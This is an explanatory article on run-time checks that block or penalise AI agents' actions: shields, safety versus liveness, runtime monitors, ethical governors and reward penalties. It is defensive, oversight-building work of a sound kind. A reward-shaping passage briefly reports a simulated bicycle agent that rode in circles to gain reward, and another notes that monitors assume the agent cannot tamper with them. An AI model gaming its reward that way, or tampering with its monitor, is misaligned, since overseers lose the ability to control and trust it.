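# Boolean ethical checks that block or penalise an AI agent's actions at run time

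## What a true-or-false check on an agent's actions is

A boolean check is a true-or-false test that a computer runs on each action an AI agent takes or is about to take. The result is true when the action breaks no rule. The rule may come from engineering ("the tank must not overflow"), from law or from ethics ("stay out of people's bedrooms"). The agent may be a robot, a program learning to play a game, or a language model that sends email and moves money for its user. When the result is false, the designer's two basic options are to block the action, by removing or replacing it before it happens, or to leave it available and subtract a penalty from the score that the agent tries to maximise.

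### The agent's decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the few terms used to describe all such agents. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is a description of its situation, and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This move is called a transition, and it comes with a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a way of acting, given as the probability of selecting each action in each state.

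The agent tries to maximise the return, which adds up all the rewards to come and counts later ones for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ is the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

Suppose a delivery robot with this discount factor earns 10 for reaching its goal and 0 for every other move. A short route takes two moves, the first of which enters a private room. A long route takes four moves and stays in the corridors. The 10 is discounted once for each move before the one that earns it, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the short route and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 on the long one. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot enters the room, a robot that has learned to maximise its return will take the short route through it.

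### From a norm to a test

The function c(s, a, s') denotes the check on a move from state s to state s' by action a. For the robot, c is false whenever s' is the private room and true otherwise. Because c has only two values, it is false whether the robot puts one wheel over the threshold or spends an hour by the bed.

The s' in this definition is a problem in practice, because the new state does not exist until the robot moves. If actions have predictable effects, a program can compute the new state in advance. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for agents that call software tools. The monitor suspends each call, computes the state that the call would produce, and tests that state with a predicate that returns "allow" or "block".

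When an action's outcome is uncertain, the test has to cover every possible outcome. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses a function that depends only on the state and action and equals 1 only for actions that a verification method has shown to be safe. Such methods usually overestimate the set of states an action could lead to and require every state in that set to be acceptable. The function may therefore reject a harmless action, but it never accepts a harmful one as long as the model behind it covers everything that can happen.

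An ethical check has the same mathematical form as any other check. It is ethical because someone started with a norm, such as respect for privacy, and translated it into facts that a machine can observe. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls designs that use such checks constraint-based. They treat only some of a system's reasoning as involving ethics, and they put that part in a subsystem that limits the rest. She contrasts them with "global" designs, which treat every decision as an ethical one.

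*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules, most of them with "unless" clauses, for a humanoid robot that guides diabetic patients through diet and exercise. One rule concerns the door of the training room. A closed door protects the patient's privacy, but exercise in a hot room is dangerous. The rule model defines "too warm" as 26 °C or more, which makes the condition either true or false. The ethical description of the world contains only the facts that bear on the chosen principles and leaves out the rest of the robot's internal state.

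The enforcement software selected the response that the rules prescribed in all 750 simulated cases. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but it is not evidence that 26 is the right number. The authors based the content of the rules on interviews with four academic experts, who did not always agree. One clause withholds a patient's data when the patient has not consented. One expert regarded this as a legal requirement, while two others saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The robot evaluates the same condition on either view, and the boolean check returns only a verdict, without the reason for it.

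For the delivery robot the translation is short. "Respect the residents' privacy" becomes "the robot's position is outside the room marked on its map".

### Moments, histories and promises

The private-room rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state or at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives another example, a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The current water level shows whether the tank complies. The tank's valve has a different sort of rule. To limit wear, it must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so checking whether it may close requires knowing when it opened.

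Both rules are safety properties in the technical sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985) define in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a safety property if every run of the system that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation could undo the violation.

Alpern and Schneider contrast this with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. "The robot delivers the parcel" is a liveness property. However long the robot has taken, it could still deliver the parcel, so no finite stretch of behaviour can show that the property has been violated. They also prove that every property of a single run is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel and never enter the room" combines the liveness property of delivering the parcel with the safety property of never entering the room.

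The distinction matters because a step-by-step check can enforce only the safety part. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved this for mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor must base each decision only on the steps so far, and it must reject a bad run after a finite time. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the analysis to gates that approve or refuse a language-model agent's actions before they take irreversible effect. His example of an unenforceable rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a proposed payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it refuses, it also stops an agent that would have followed the rule by paying and then confirming. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but the gate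 cannot delay actions.

Designers often avoid this problem by adding a deadline. Schneider notes that "nobody is denied the resource for ever" is not a safety property, whereas "nobody is denied it for longer than a fixed maximum" is. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set the shortest possible deadline. Their simulated agent must respond to a closed door by opening it, and the monitor forces it to do so at the next step. This works because the simulated agent can always open the door at once. The deadline can also be an event. The rules that *VIGIL* (2026), an enforcement system for tool-using agents, handles include obligations that the agent must meet before it releases a document or other product.

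A requirement that something eventually happens, with no deadline, has to be expressed outside the check, normally in the reward. A robot that never leaves its charging station violates no safety property. Schneider makes the general point that ruling out more behaviour can never break a safety rule, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. The delivery robot therefore needs the reward of 10 at the goal to make it deliver the parcel, in addition to the check that keeps it out of the room.

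### How a small automaton carries the history

The valve rule still needs a memory, which designers supply with an automaton, a simple device that is always in one of a set of states and changes state as it reads each step. Schneider's first example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so the monitor can store a single bit instead of the whole log. It starts in "no file read", and reading a file moves it permanently to "file read". That state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one.

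That rule stands in for its designer's real aim, which is to keep secrets from leaking. Schneider shows that no monitor of this type can enforce that aim exactly, because whether information has flowed from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor observes only one. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which also stops harmless messages. A privacy norm such as "nobody should be able to infer that a resident is ill" has the same limit, which is one reason checks tend to concern doors and recipients instead.

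For the valve, Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the two steps after that. With one step per second, this gives the three seconds. Four automaton states are enough to keep track:

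| Automaton state | "Open" leads to | "Close" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open for 1 s | Closed |
| Open for 1 s | Open for 2 s | Violation |
| Open for 2 s | Open for 3 s or more | Violation |
| Open for 3 s or more | Open for 3 s or more | Closed |

(The full specification also makes a closed valve stay closed for three seconds, which takes a few more states.)

Combining the state of the tank and the state of the automaton into one enlarged state makes the rule an ordinary check on a single step. The check is false when the action is "close" and the automaton reads one or two seconds, and true otherwise.

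Alshiekh and colleagues give the learning agent this enlarged state too, with good reason. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Once the valve rule is in force, the water level meets that requirement only when combined with the automaton's state.

The memory can also hold numbers. One of Ray's rules caps the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A counter for each recipient and day stores the amount transferred so far, and the check passes if that amount plus the proposed transfer stays within the cap. *VIGIL* turns each rule into a formula about the finite record of the agent's tool calls, and an automatic solver decides whether the formula holds. This suits rules such as "take this action only after that safeguard".

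A check that remembers the past can still allow an action that could lead to a violation later. For example, opening the valve on a nearly full tank breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay open, and the tank may overflow in the meantime. A shield is a component, computed from the rule and a model of the environment, that is meant to catch such actions.

### Where a check can act

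A check can act before the agent chooses an action, between the choice and its execution, or through the agent's reward. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research on enforcement in much the same way.

A check that runs before the agent chooses tests every available action and offers the agent only those that pass. In a learning program, this is usually done with an action mask, a list of true and false values that sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero. The delivery robot would not have "enter the room" among its options at the start of its journey.

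If the check runs after the agent chooses, the agent may propose any action, and the computer substitutes another when the proposal fails. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to find the substitute. Replacement uses any safe action, such as a random one or the output of a fail-safe controller. Projection uses the safe action closest to the proposal, which suits a steering angle, but closeness may have no meaning when the agent chooses from a short list of commands. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent provide a ranked list of actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. They say a large advantage of placing the shield after the choice is that it works with an already trained agent, which needs no information about the shield.

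When the check is part of the reward, the action goes ahead, and if c(s, a, s') is false the agent receives r − p instead of r, where p is the penalty. Such penalties are an old practice in the field. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests negative rewards for a can-collecting robot when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. This approach also avoids the difficulty about s', because the new state can be inspected before the penalty is applied, but by then the violation has already happened. Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, under which an agent can try every action, safe or not, and they warn that behaviour may be unsafe, especially early in training.

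A rule's content does not determine the check's position. In Mallozzi and colleagues' framework, the designer writes each rule once and then chooses a mode. In "shaping" mode, a violation changes only the reward. In "enforcing" mode, the monitor also stops the action, so the agent can lose reward for an action that never reached the environment.

Blocking at either point removes the delivery robot's short route, so the robot takes the long one for a return of 7.29. A penalty leaves both routes open but lowers the return on the short one, so the robot's choice depends on the size of p.

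## The case for blocking forbidden actions

However large a fixed penalty p is, a valuable enough parcel will make the robot cut through the private room, because the short route's advantage over the long one grows in proportion to the reward. Blocking makes "enter the room" unavailable, so the robot would take the long way round even if the parcel were worth 1,000 instead of 10.

Supporters of blocking think a prohibition should hold however much reward an agent could gain by breaking it. They also want a guarantee that does not depend on how well the agent has learned. A robot trained with penalties has to learn that entering a forbidden room is penalised, and until then it may go in. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to uphold a rule both during and after training, "regardless of how fast the learning process converges".

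### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early version of the idea for armed military robots. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within set limits. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Just Security's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, lists it as one of four components. The governor reviews an action after the robot has chosen it, whereas "ethical behavioral control" limits which actions the robot can choose. The other two components revise the robot's constraints after the event and help people assign responsibility to a human when the robot acts unethically.

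In a simulated prototype of the governor, each prohibition is a logical formula about the situation. The formula that protects cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. If any formula is true, the governor stops the attack. In one test, a simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was permitted to attack. When its controller proposed to fire, the governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a landmark, and reported which rule was responsible.

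The governor checks all the prohibitions first, which keeps them out of any trade-off. If none is violated, it checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack, and only then weighs the expected harm to civilians against the target's military importance. In another test, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The prohibition on damaging hospitals ruled out some points for releasing the weapon, regardless of the convoy's importance. After weighing civilian harm against military importance, the governor chose a release point that also spared the flats but could kill the people in the taxi.

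A block protects only what someone has thought to list, and here there was a specific rule for the hospital but none for the taxi. The robot must also recognise what is listed, and Arkin's design assumes that robots will be able to tell combatants from civilians reliably. He told Robohub that he believed the same framework could work for service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

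Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, criticise the first ethical layers for only being able to veto actions. A robot that only blocks its own harmful moves can comply by standing still while a person walks towards a hole. Their layer therefore simulates each task the robot's controller proposes and predicts how close the person will come to danger. If every task leaves the person too close, the layer adds three new ones, each sending the robot to a different point on the person's predicted path. It then picks the best task using rules in a fixed order of priority. For the demonstration, the researchers used Asimov's three laws as a stand-in for a real code of ethics.

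The ethical layer was separate from the rest of the controller, so it could be verified on its own. The verification used model checking, in which a program works through every possible execution of a piece of software. The results cover the layer's choices given its information about the world, so if the robot has mistaken a hole for a rug, a correct choice can still end badly.

### Why testing the next state is too late

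Checking an action just before it happens is too late to enforce many rules. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose a car can reduce its speed by one square per step before each move. At speed 3, a car that brakes as hard as it can covers 2 squares, then 1, and then stops, so it needs 3 free squares. With only 2, it cannot avoid leaving the road. A check on only the next state does not detect this, because braking moves the car forward 2 squares and leaves it on the road. The check detects the problem one step later, when every available action takes the car off the road.

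The check has to test the stronger condition that the agent could still avoid a violation forever from the next state. The states that meet this condition form the viability kernel. For the car, the kernel includes speed 3 with 3 free squares but not speed 3 with 2.

Könighofer and colleagues find that in most older work on runtime enforcement, the enforcer changes a system's behaviour only when its record of steps is about to violate the rule. They argue that this may be too late for a learning agent in a physical setting, because the setting keeps changing while the enforcer works out what to do.

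### How to compute a shield

A shield tests each action against the viability kernel. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs before the agent starts learning:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, like the one for the valve, with an error state that it enters when a violation occurs.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment, which they call an abstraction. It describes what could happen after each action, without probabilities or rewards. It may include events that never occur in reality, but it must not omit any that do.
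3. Combine the automaton and the model into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The agent chooses the actions and the environment chooses what happens. The agent loses if the automaton ever enters its error state.
4. Find the winning region W, which contains every game state from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. To do this, start with all the states that break no rule. Remove any state in which every action could lead outside the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
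5. In each state g, permit exactly the actions that are certain to stay in W:

permitted(g) = {a : every possible outcome of a in g lies in W}

W is the viability kernel as far as it can be determined from the model. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the result covers every outcome in the model, including the unlucky ones, even though no real tank or street is trying to break the rule. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, so it may be small and finite even when the environment has infinitely many states.

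The delivery robot doesn't need the shield. It can stop at any doorway, so W contains every position outside the room, and the shield permits the same moves as the simple check.

### The water tank

A hot-water tank holds 100 litres, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The level must stay above 0 and below 100, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy by learning how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield that enforces the limits on the level and the valve contains no information about energy.

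The rules and the model combine into a game with 602 states. One is the error state, and another covers every case where the real tank does something the model excludes. The remaining 600 each pair a stage of the valve rule with a water level, and most of the 602 states are in W.

The resulting shield never lets the valve open when the level is above 93. The reason is the worst case, in which 2 litres flow in every second and none flow out:

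| Level when the valve opens | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 (violation) |

The fourth step of the method finds this limit by working backwards. If the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98, closing it breaks the valve rule, and leaving it open could raise the level to 100. The computation therefore removes that state from W. The state before it, with the valve open for one second and the level at 96, now has no safe action either, so the computation removes it too. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to that state, so the shield blocks it. The state with the valve closed at 94 remains in W because the agent can leave the valve closed.

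The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. A valve that has just closed must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may flow out. Closing it at level 4 leaves at least 1 litre, but closing it at level 3 could empty the tank. When the level gets too low, the shield therefore opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

Some of the blocked actions would have done no harm. If 1 litre per second flows in and 1 flows out, opening the valve at a level of 94 leaves the level unchanged. The shield still blocks the action because the model includes worse combinations of inflow and outflow.

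The computation also has to include both rules at once. A shield for the level rule alone would allow the valve to open when the level is 95, since it could close again in time, and a shield for the valve rule alone would allow this too. But two seconds later the level could be 99, and the first shield would then forbid leaving the valve open while the second would forbid closing it. Schneider's monitors, which stop a program instead of steering it, do not have this problem, and several of them running side by side enforce all of their rules together.

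### Listing permitted actions or correcting the chosen one

A shield can use the winning region either to list the permitted actions before the agent chooses or to correct the agent's choice afterwards. The first approach resembles Arkin's behavioral control, and the second resembles his governor.

Listing and correcting shields give the same guarantee, so the choice between them depends on the agent. A listing shield requires a learning program that can handle a changing list of actions. A correcting shield doesn't, but the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from an action that never took place. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the agent for the rejected action or giving that action the reward the substitute earned. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing forbidden actions, and rewarding them gives it no reason to stop, so the shield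 has to stay in place after training.

Unlike a listing shield, a correcting shield can also show what the agent tried to do. Arkin's governor uses this information to notify the operator and prompt the robot to make a new plan. An operator may want to know that a delivery robot tries to enter the private room 50 times a day, even if it never gets in.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. The agent starts in W, which contains no state that breaks the rule. W is constructed so that every state in it has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in W. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent never leaves W. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it applies equally to an agent that is untrained, badly trained or acting at random.

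The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action creates a real chance of a later violation whatever the agent does next. Any shield that permitted the action would therefore lose the guarantee.

This minimum depends on the model. A designer who knew that at least 1 litre per second always flows out of the tank could let the valve open at levels up to 96 instead of 93. The result also requires the game to be finite. Könighofer and colleagues note that for systems with continuous positions and speeds, no general algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer. Researchers who work on such systems either limit themselves to simple dynamics or accept enforcers that block more than necessary.

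The main assumption is that the model covers everything the environment can do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the level could rise from 93 to 102 in three seconds, and the tank would overflow even though the shield was working as designed. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only where the model is correct. The "never" in the proof is therefore only as reliable as the flow rates in the model. This is still an advantage over a guarantee that depends on training, because an engineer can measure a flow rate before the agent takes its first action.

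### Cutting branches in a planner

Some agents plan by searching through possible sequences of actions. The search forms a tree, with one branch for each action available at each step. If an action fails the check, the planner can discard the whole branch that follows it, because no later action can undo a violation of a safety property.

Blocking forbidden actions can save a lot of computation. With three actions available at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible plans, and ruling out one first action eliminates 19,683 of them without examining any. Blocking also prevents a large reward from outweighing the prohibition. When a delivery robot's planner discards the move into a private room, it never calculates the reward the robot could reach by going through that room.

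In *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, Hayshi, Taheri and colleagues apply the check to complete plans instead. Their agent plans transfers of personal data between servers inside and outside the European Union. The planner proposes its lowest-cost plan, and a separate legal checker rejects the plan if any action in it is illegal. The planner then proposes the plan with the next lowest cost, and continues until it has enough legal plans or runs out. An ethical checker ranks the remaining plans, first by technical safety and then by the sensitivity of the data.

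A planner of this kind may propose many plans that begin with the same illegal transfer, which pruning would avoid. However, specialists in each country's law can write and update the legal checker without changing the planner. The design also blocks illegal plans but only compares the ethical merits of legal ones, so an ethical criterion never removes the last remaining plan.

The ethical principle behind the check determines whether a planner may cut a branch. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel test complete plans against several principles, using two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the tram's path. Lindner and colleagues classify pushing the man as bad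 in itself and pulling the lever as neutral.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Can the planner cut a branch as soon as the test fails? | Difficulty of testing a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself (deontology) | Permitted | Forbidden | Yes | Polynomial time |
| The plan causes no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | No | co-NP-complete |
| No reachable outcome is better (utilitarianism) | Permitted | Permitted | No | PSPACE-complete |

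Under the deontological principle, a planner can safely cut a branch once it contains a bad action, because that action stays in the plan however the plan continues. A utilitarian planner may need to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The no-harm principle, in this version, applies to the final state, so a later action can repair the damage and make the plan permissible again. Lindner and colleagues mention that the designer can exclude such repairs by adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true. The violation is then permanent, so the planner can cut the branch.

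The last column of the table shows how the computation each test needs grows with the size of the problem. The deontological test checks each action once. The no-harm test must determine whether leaving out some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. For co-NP-complete problems like this one, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The utilitarian test is thought to be harder still, because it compares the plan's result with every outcome the agent could have reached. Prohibitions on particular actions take much less computation to test, which is a practical argument for blocking whenever a norm can be written as such a prohibition.

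### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider proves that a monitor which can only stop a program is limited to enforcing safety properties. He also shows that it can't enforce all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because the clock keeps running after the program stops. It can enforce a limit measured in program steps, because stopping the program also stops the count.

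The water tank has the same difficulty. Stopping the controller while the valve is closed won't keep the tank from running dry, because people go on drawing water. The shield succeeds because it can also open the valve when "open" is the only permitted action left. A gate that can only refuse actions cannot do this. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) make this point about language-model agents. Their gate works even if the agent doesn't obey, but it cannot make the agent carry out a step it has left undone.

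In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require it to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves any run that already obeys the rule. The monitor holds actions back while the program continues as though they had happened, then releases them once the whole sequence is valid. Such a monitor could enforce Ray's rule that a confirmation must follow every payment.

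Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a given finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run keeps returning to points at which everything so far is valid. This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". It does not include "every file that the program opens must eventually be closed" when there are two or more files. A program could always open a second file before closing the first. It would close every file eventually, but the files would never all be closed at once, so the monitor could never safely release the actions.

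The method also fails when the program needs an action's real effect to continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives, because no one can reply to an email that hasn't been sent. Similarly, a robot cannot continue from a place it hasn't reached. For agents that act on the world, holding back actions therefore adds less than the theorem might suggest.

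All these results assume that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor and that every relevant action passes through it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. A rule against sending messages is enforceable only if its designer has found every way to send one.

### The need for a model

The most common practical objection to shields is that somebody has to write a model of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is attractive largely because the agent can learn without one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main downside of their method. They argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, nobody can identify them without at least an approximate model of when each action is safe.

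They also stress that the model can contain very little. One of their experiments used *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine picks up divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received images of the screen, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers on board. In a driving simulation, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield took two seconds to compute.

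The task is often harder than these examples suggest. The *Seaquest* shield read its inputs directly from the game simulator, whereas a robot in a building has to estimate them from its sensors. Könighofer and colleagues also report that analysing every state in advance becomes impractical in large environments. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is between decisions, but this analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time.

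Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has seen few applications in the field, nine years after the original work on it. They attribute this partly to poor software, and they have written a library that computes a shield and connects it to standard learning programs as an action mask. The library can generate the model it needs automatically for a family of small grid-based games. For other environments, the user still has to write the model, which they say can take considerable effort and expertise.

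The reply that a model is unavoidable is correct for an agent that must never break the rule, even on its first day. An agent that is allowed some violations can learn from them which actions to avoid. The delivery robot's model is a floor plan, which the building's owner probably already has, so there is little reason to let the robot learn about the private room by going in.

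## The case for penalising violations instead

Many agents have no equivalent of the delivery robot's floor plan. For example, nobody has a full model of how a person will react to a chatbot's questions. A designer can still penalise violations in these cases, because the computer only has to recognise a violation after it happens.

Supporters of penalties also argue that a block can keep an agent out of a private room without teaching it to stay out. An agent penalised for each violation learns to expect less reward from the actions that lead to one, and it keeps those expectations if someone later removes the monitor. A penalty also allows the agent to break a minor rule when following it would have much worse consequences.

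### The price of entering the room

With a penalty p, the agent learns from this reward instead of r:

penalised reward = r − p·[check fails]

The bracket equals 1 when c(s, a, s') is false and 0 when it is true.

The delivery robot's short route enters the private room on the first move, so a penalty of p reduces that route's return from 9 to 9 − p. The long route still returns 7.29, so the robot prefers it once p exceeds 9 − 7.29 = 1.71.

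Above 1.71, the exact size of p makes no difference until circumstances change. Suppose someone closes the long route by locking a corridor door. Staying put earns 0 and going through the room earns 9 − p, so the robot will go through the room if p is less than 9.

| Penalty p | Both routes open | Long route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.71 | Short route | Short route |
| Between 1.71 and 9 | Long route | Short route |
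| Above 9 | Long route | Stays put |

With a penalty in the middle row, the robot behaves as if the rule were "keep out unless there is no other way to deliver". The designer gets this exception without having to write it. Blocking always gives the behaviour in the bottom row.

If the goal is worth 100 instead of 10, the short route returns 90 − p and the long one 72.9, so the threshold rises to 17.1. A robot with a penalty of 5 keeps out of the room for an ordinary parcel but cuts through it for this one. That may be right if the parcel contains urgent medicine, and wrong if the sender simply paid for express delivery. The penalty sets the rate at which the robot trades privacy for delivery, so a designer who wants the rule to hold for every parcel has to raise the penalty as the value of the goal rises.

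### When the agent cannot keep every rule

Penalties are especially useful when rules conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, start with a planner that looks for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all of an agent's norms. If the norms can't all be satisfied, every behaviour has zero probability of satisfying them all, so the planner can't rank a minor violation above a disastrous one.

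Their solution is to let the agent suspend a norm for one step at a time, at a cost equal to the norm's weight. A simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Suppose someone is talking while walking towards a room with a dangerous mess on the floor. If a robot warned them, it would break the norm against interrupting, weighted at 5, but it could prevent an injury weighted at 40,000. With these weights, the robot should interrupt.

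The weights also imply trade-offs that the designer may never have considered. Without discounting, 8,000 steps of interrupting people carry the same total penalty as one step in which somebody is injured. Anyone who rejects that comparison has to change the weights or remove the norm against injury from the trade-off.

### Why some penalties change nothing

Designers often add extra rewards and penalties just to help an agent learn faster. This practice, known as reward shaping, can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It was rewarded for moving towards its destination and not penalised for moving away, so each circle earned more reward.

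Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" proves that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, and that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in every environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea for the case without discounting, where the shaping rewards around any loop must add up to zero, so an agent that rides a bicycle back to its starting point gains no shaping reward overall.

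For the same reason, this kind of shaping cannot forbid anything. Suppose the designer gives the private room a potential of −10 and every other place a potential of 0. The delivery robot receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 when it enters the room and 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 when it leaves. The 10 arrives one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the penalty. The short route therefore still has a return of 9, and the robot still takes it.

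Many learning programs keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping leads to the same learning updates as starting with different Q-values. Here, the robot starts with low Q-values for the room and corrects them through experience.

A penalty meant to enforce a rule therefore has to change which policy is best. The designer needs a guarantee that the new best policy follows the rule and performs as well as any other policy that follows it.

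### When a finite penalty is enough

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues consider a system with a set of failure states that it must never enter, and they subtract a penalty p from the reward when it enters one. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

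The proof compares states inside and outside the viability kernel. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable, so raising the penalty p lowers the value of those states without limit. Inside it, the agent can always avoid the penalty by following a safe policy, so the value of those states can't fall below the return of the best safe policy. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying in it.

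Raising p further then doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour, because the agent never incurs the penalty. It acts as it would under a perfect shield, even though nobody has computed the kernel.

The required penalty depends heavily on how long failure takes to arrive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a version in which an unsafe state is a trap that charges the agent C at every step from then on. Let the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and suppose that an agent that has made a fatal mistake reaches the trap within H steps. Staying safe forever is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). After a fatal mistake, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps before the charges begin. For the mistake to be worse than any safe choice, it is enough that

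C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty C has to exceed 1.87 when H is 10, and 193 when H is 50. The agent discounts a distant penalty so strongly that only a very large one affects its current choice.

Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. For the car that needs three free squares to stop, that means penalising it when it has only two left, before it leaves the road. But someone must then know which states make failure unavoidable, and penalties were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

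The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it gets a reward of 1 only when it is at rest at the desired position, any penalty above zero is enough. If it gets 1 whenever it is near the right height, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it must outweigh the reward for passing through that height at a speed that will make the satellite crash.

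In an extreme case, the ordinary reward is zero everywhere and only failure is penalised. A state then has a negative value exactly when failure is unavoidable from it. An agent that learned these values perfectly would have learned the viability kernel from experience, without a model, but only after failing many times.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that each action has a single, predictable result, that the agent starts inside the viability kernel, and that there is a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. The delivery robot meets these conditions. However, failure in the main theorem is permanent, whereas the robot can leave the private room and still collect its reward. Massiani and colleagues note that the result extends to such cases with a higher threshold.

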